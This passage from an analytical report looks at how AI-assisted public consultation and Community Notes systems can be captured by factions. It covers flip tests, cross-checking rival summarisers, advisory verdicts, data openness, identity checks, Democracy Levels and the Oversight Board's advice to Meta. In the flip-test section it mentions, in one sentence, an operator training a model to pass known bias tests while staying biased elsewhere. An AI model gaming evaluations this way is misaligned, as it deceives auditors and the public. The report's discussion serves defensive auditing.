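A captured system does less damage if people can compare its verdict with those of other systems. A council could give the same consultation responses to two summarisers from different suppliers and investigate any large difference. The Department for Transport uses several models within one tool, which helps catch random mistakes but doesn't protect against manipulation by the department itself.

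Two systems cost more than one, and officials might choose whichever summary they prefer. Competition can also weaken if the tool that people trusted first recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publicly evaluate other people's tools, which would cost less than building their own.

A faction could defeat the comparison by influencing a source that several systems use, such as Grokipedia. The systems need different owners, training data and sources, but outsiders can rarely verify that the training data differs.

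### Swapping the party's name

A chatbot may judge the same conduct more harshly in one party than in another. To detect this, a tester could describe a councillor from the north-bank party who misled residents about repairs to the bridge, then change only the party and compare the answers. Forethought calls such comparisons "flip tests" and proposes using them to check whether models also favour their makers. Anthropic's comparison of requests from opposite political sides, described earlier, is a related test that companies already use.

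The tests cost little to run, but one pair of answers proves little because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. Suppose a chatbot condemns the north-bank councillor in 50 per cent of its answers and the south-bank one in 60 per cent. A tester would need roughly 390 answers about each councillor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

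Real parties behave differently, so equal treatment is a fair standard only when both versions of a test contain the same facts. This makes invented politicians better test subjects than real ones. An operator could train a model to pass known tests while leaving it biased elsewhere, which is why Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time. A system could also get a perfect score and still investigate one party's claims while ignoring the other's.

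### Keeping the verdict advisory

A faction gains less from controlling an AI system's verdict if that verdict isn't binding. If binding machine verdicts were banned, a minister could read an AI summary but would have to make the decision and give reasons for it. Government consultations, including the one on vapes, mostly work this way already.

The drawback of making verdicts non-binding is that officials can ignore them even when the system has not been manipulated. Officials can also follow verdicts without thinking, and a minister who signed every summary without reading it would still technically be making the decisions.

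The ban suits consultations better than Community Notes. If a person at X had to approve each note, the company would gain the power to override notes, which it says it doesn't have. A better approach for notes is to limit their consequences. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts with notes, whereas X stops such posts from earning advertising revenue, so a faction has more to gain from capturing X's system.

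### Open data helps auditors and attackers

Chuai and colleagues used X's public data to check X's verdicts, and Selvam and colleagues used the same kind of data to simulate an attack. An attacker could use the simulation's method to calculate each account's political position and find notes that need only a few more ratings. Withholding the data would make this harder, but outsiders could no longer tell whether X was applying its own rules.

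Open data can also endanger contributors. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, warns that ratings may reveal people's political opinions and that someone could infer their identities from patterns of behaviour. In a repressive country, this could lead to surveillance or violence. The Board nevertheless wants Meta to publish as much as X does, including the text of notes, ratings, status histories and enrolment data. Meta has said it plans to, but it gave the Board only confidential summary figures.

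One compromise is to publish the code immediately and the individual ratings two weeks later, when notes on X usually lock. Attackers could no longer watch the scores live, and auditors could still recompute every verdict. But two weeks is a long time in an election campaign, so independent researchers, chosen by someone other than the operator, should be able to see the data immediately.

Attackers would adapt to the delay by creating test accounts and observing which notes appear. This is slower than downloading the scores, but a government could do it. Total secrecy would therefore hurt auditors, who need the complete data, more than it would hurt the most capable attackers.

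### Identity checks keep out real people too

Meta requires contributors to be over 18 and to have an account more than six months old, no serious violations, and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. It then admits people gradually and at random from a waiting list, so that a faction can't sign up a group of accounts and immediately use them on a particular post. Meta told the Board that it had so far found no coordinated gaming. The Board couldn't verify this, and it expects AI to make large numbers of accounts easier to run.

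Stricter checks would stop more fake accounts but also shut out more real people. Suppose 10,000 residents and 1,000 fake accounts apply to rate notes in the bridge city, and a check of official documents stops 95 per cent of the fakes and 5 per cent of the residents. That leaves 50 fakes and 9,500 residents. The fakes' share falls from 9 per cent to about half of one per cent, but 500 residents are shut out.

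But people who lack the right documents are rarely a random group. If 600 recent immigrants applied and 300 of them are among the 500 excluded residents, their share of the real raters falls from 6 per cent to 3.2 per cent. A faction that wanted to silence immigrants could defend the check as ordinary security. People who fear their government may also stay away even if they have the right documents.

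An outside body could confirm that each applicant is a distinct person without giving the platform their name. This would protect contributors from the platform but give factions another body to capture. It would also do nothing about Shadow of Ezra's subscribers, because real people who answer a Telegram appeal can pass any identity check. Strict checks make the most sense where fake accounts are the main threat and nearly everyone has the required documents. Elsewhere, light checks combined with random requests to rate particular notes would exclude fewer people.

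### How much power the public has

These safeguards can make a consultation fair without giving the public any power over the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) measures that power with the Democracy Levels, a scale from L0 to L5 that describes how much of a decision an authority, such as a company or council, has handed over to a democratic process. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the bridge toll.

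| Level | What the public process does | The bridge toll |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council sets the toll |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which asks when it likes | The council reads a consultation summary and decides |
| L2 | Writes a full decision, which the authority can amend or veto in ways fixed beforehand | A panel's toll takes effect unless the council vetoes it |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's toll takes effect |
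| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | Any proposed increase triggers a panel |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Residents control the rules for calling panels |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts and at L1 for its policy advice, though they add that the Board was not designed to represent the public. By the same reasoning, Consult is at L1. Community Notes looks like L4 for individual notes, because raters' verdicts take effect without X's approval, but it is at L0 for the scoring rules, which X changes alone.

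The scale helps expose companies that advertise public control but offer only consultation. It doesn't measure the quality of the public process. If a faction filled most of the seats on a binding panel, the panel would stay at L3, and the faction would gain more than it could from an advisory one. Ovadya and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against moving up the levels before a process is ready.

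A separate set of questions covers who takes part, how well informed they are, and how well the process resists manipulation. According to the sample answers for the Habermas Machine, nobody has fully tested its robustness, and coordinated, biased input could influence it. The answers are written judgements with no score or pass mark, so an operator assessing its own system could be generous. Someone would still have to attack the system to find out how well it resists manipulation.

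A ban on binding machine verdicts doesn't rule out the higher levels. A language model could draft a statement, which a panel could then revise and put to its own binding vote.

### What current rules require

Existing rules cover some of these safeguards, but mostly for public bodies.

| Rule | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US law on federal advisory committees | Fairly balanced membership | Doesn't cover a platform's raters |
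| US law on agency rule-making | Notice before most rules take effect | Doesn't cover a company's code |
| White House guidance on buying language models (2025) | Basic documentation and a way to report biased answers | Covers only models that federal agencies buy |
| EU Digital Services Act | Access to data for approved researchers studying serious risks | Covers only the largest platforms and search engines |
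| English case law on consultation | Conscientious consideration of responses | Sets no standard for AI summaries |

Under the English rule, a minister who relied on a badly distorted summary could face a legal challenge, though a court would have to decide how much distortion was too much. Weinberg notes that AI in public deliberation has no established international standard or certification, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms.

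The most detailed official advice on notes comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta asked which countries it should leave out when it expands them beyond the United States. Its main recommendations are:

- Leave out countries in crisis or protracted conflict, those with a history of large disinformation networks, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access.
- Leave out repressive countries with weak civil societies until Meta has shown that contributors' identities are safe against determined attackers.
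- Don't introduce notes before or during a major election if testing shows that the safeguards can't handle the risks.
- Wait where the system can't support a country's languages, and take extreme care where the divisions that drive violence don't fit on a single line.

The last recommendation concerns overlooked minorities. The Board warns that two rival majorities could agree on a harmful note because they share a prejudice against a third group. Experts told the Board that the algorithm could handle several divisions at once.

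The Board also found that people can't appeal against a note on their own post, although they can appeal against a fact-checker's label. Meta is considering letting them request more ratings. A note's status doesn't lock until two weeks after the note appears, which gives an organised group time to vote it down.

The Board's advice isn't binding. Its one formal recommendation was that Meta report every six months, during the initial expansion, on its criteria for choosing countries. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was "implementing in part" and would tell the Board about any criteria it considered. When Meta announced its Latin American tests in September, the Oversight Board (2026) said it hadn't yet received the first report. It added that some of the test countries certainly had the risk factors it had described.

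Mündges (2026) writes in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that the list includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. Both have repressive governments, so a full launch there would be hard to reconcile with the Board's advice. A test is easier to defend, because no notes will be visible to the public and fact-checkers will keep working during it. But contributors can already sign up, and the risk to their privacy begins when they do.

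Meta reports more than 1.4 million American contributors and over 50,000 published notes. Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what publication rate or speed would count as success, or how much coordinated rating would make it intervene. Without such thresholds, Meta can call almost any result a success. Just Security argues that the Board can be a meaningful check on a platform's power. The Board has made Meta's omissions public, but it can't stop the expansion.

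### When insiders capture an independent body

Bodies more independent than the Oversight Board have a different weakness. If owners and governments can't interfere with a body, they also can't rescue it when its own members take it over. That happened at Croatian Wikipedia, which had nearly complete control over its own affairs.

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, studied why Serbian Wikipedia largely avoided capture when Croatian Wikipedia did not, although the two had similar independence and faced similar threats. They interviewed members of both communities and people who worked across Wikipedia's editions. They concluded that three features together had made the Croatian edition vulnerable: it looked valuable to the people who captured it, was less open to new administrators in its early years, and relied more on personal relationships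 than on formal rules.

Community size doesn't seem to explain the difference. The Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 318 for the Serbian one. But the Bosnian edition has averaged only 44, and it doesn't appear to have suffered a similar takeover. With so few cases, the interviews can't establish how much each of the three features mattered.

The comparison helps answer the objection by suggesting that a body can be independent of its owner without letting the same insiders choose their successors, interpret the rules and judge complaints against themselves. Fixed terms and a lottery for some of the seats would keep bringing in people who owed the insiders nothing. A separate body could be given the power to hear complaints and remove members for published reasons, but not to rewrite individual verdicts.

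The power to remove members could become a route to capture, as it did when Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee. To limit this danger, the body that removes members should have no say in choosing their replacements. Removals should also take effect only after a delay, except where a member is destroying records or locking others out. Removal would then be slower than Kennedy's dismissals, which took a day, but much faster than the repair of Croatian Wikipedia.
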